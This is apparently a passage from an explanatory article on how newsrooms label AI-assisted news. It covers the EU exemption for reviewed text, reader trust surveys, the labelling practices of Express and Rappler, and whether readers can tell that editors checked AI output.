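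Before anything goes wrong, a newsroom can settle who is responsible by asking whether each reviewer can read the language, see the source, take enough time and refuse without being penalised. If the answer to any of these is no, the manager who designed the process should be held responsible for the resulting errors. The same questions would help the newsroom judge whether its review qualifies for the EU exemption.

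### What readers know about the check

Most readers don't assume that a person has carefully checked AI-assisted news. In a survey of six countries, one-third of people thought journalists always or often check AI output. Simon wrote that this share may have grown since then. Even if it has doubled, a third of readers would still doubt that journalists routinely check. He also describes surveys in which most people were uncomfortable with news made entirely by AI but accepted news made mostly by people with some AI help. Almost everyone wanted labels on at least some content, though they disagreed about which.

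In a 2025 report from Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn trust, more than 60% of respondents said news organisations should use AI only if they set clear ethical guidelines. A newsroom could meet that condition by publishing a policy it never enforces, and readers would have no easy way to find out.

Labels can tell readers about the human check, but few do. Simon gives two examples. The German tabloid Express publishes articles made mostly with AI under the invented byline Klara Indernach, whose initials match the German abbreviation for AI. A note below each article says that the newsroom edited and checked the text and names the responsible editor, so readers know whom to complain to. The Philippine news site Rappler lets readers generate a summary of an article, warns that it may contain errors and refers them to the full text. Rappler openly leaves the checking to the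 reader, since nobody else has done it.

The Gallup survey doesn't show whether a label such as the one in Express preserves more trust than a plain "AI-generated" label, because Gallup asked people how they would react to AI involvement, not what difference an editor's check would make. Before publishing its code, the Commission tested possible icons with people in several EU countries, who noticed and understood an icon better if it included a word such as "modified". The icons in the code are marked "generated" or "modified", and neither mentions a reviewer. A newspaper could run its own test by giving random groups of readers the same summary with a plain AI label, a label naming the editor who checked it, or no label. The test should also include a summary with an error, since a label that made readers trust a wrong summary would do harm.

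Yu and colleagues cite research in which readers regarded undisclosed AI use as deceptive, although disclosure can also make a text seem less credible. A publisher that uses the exemption to leave out the label avoids that immediate loss, but it may lose more credibility if readers find out about the AI later.

The exemption may also change how readers interpret the label. Under the code, the label is meant to show a text's artificial origin, not how trustworthy it is. But publishers in the EU need it only on text that nobody has properly reviewed, so readers may reasonably come to see it as a warning. In New York, the label would go on both reviewed and unreviewed text and would mean only that the text was produced mostly by AI.

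An unlabelled article in the EU may have involved no AI, AI and a careful editor, or AI and an editor who only clicked "approve". Readers can't tell which, so the exemption gives them no new reason to believe that journalists check AI-assisted text. A note naming the editor would give them a reason, but the publisher would then have to disclose the AI use that the exemption lets it omit.
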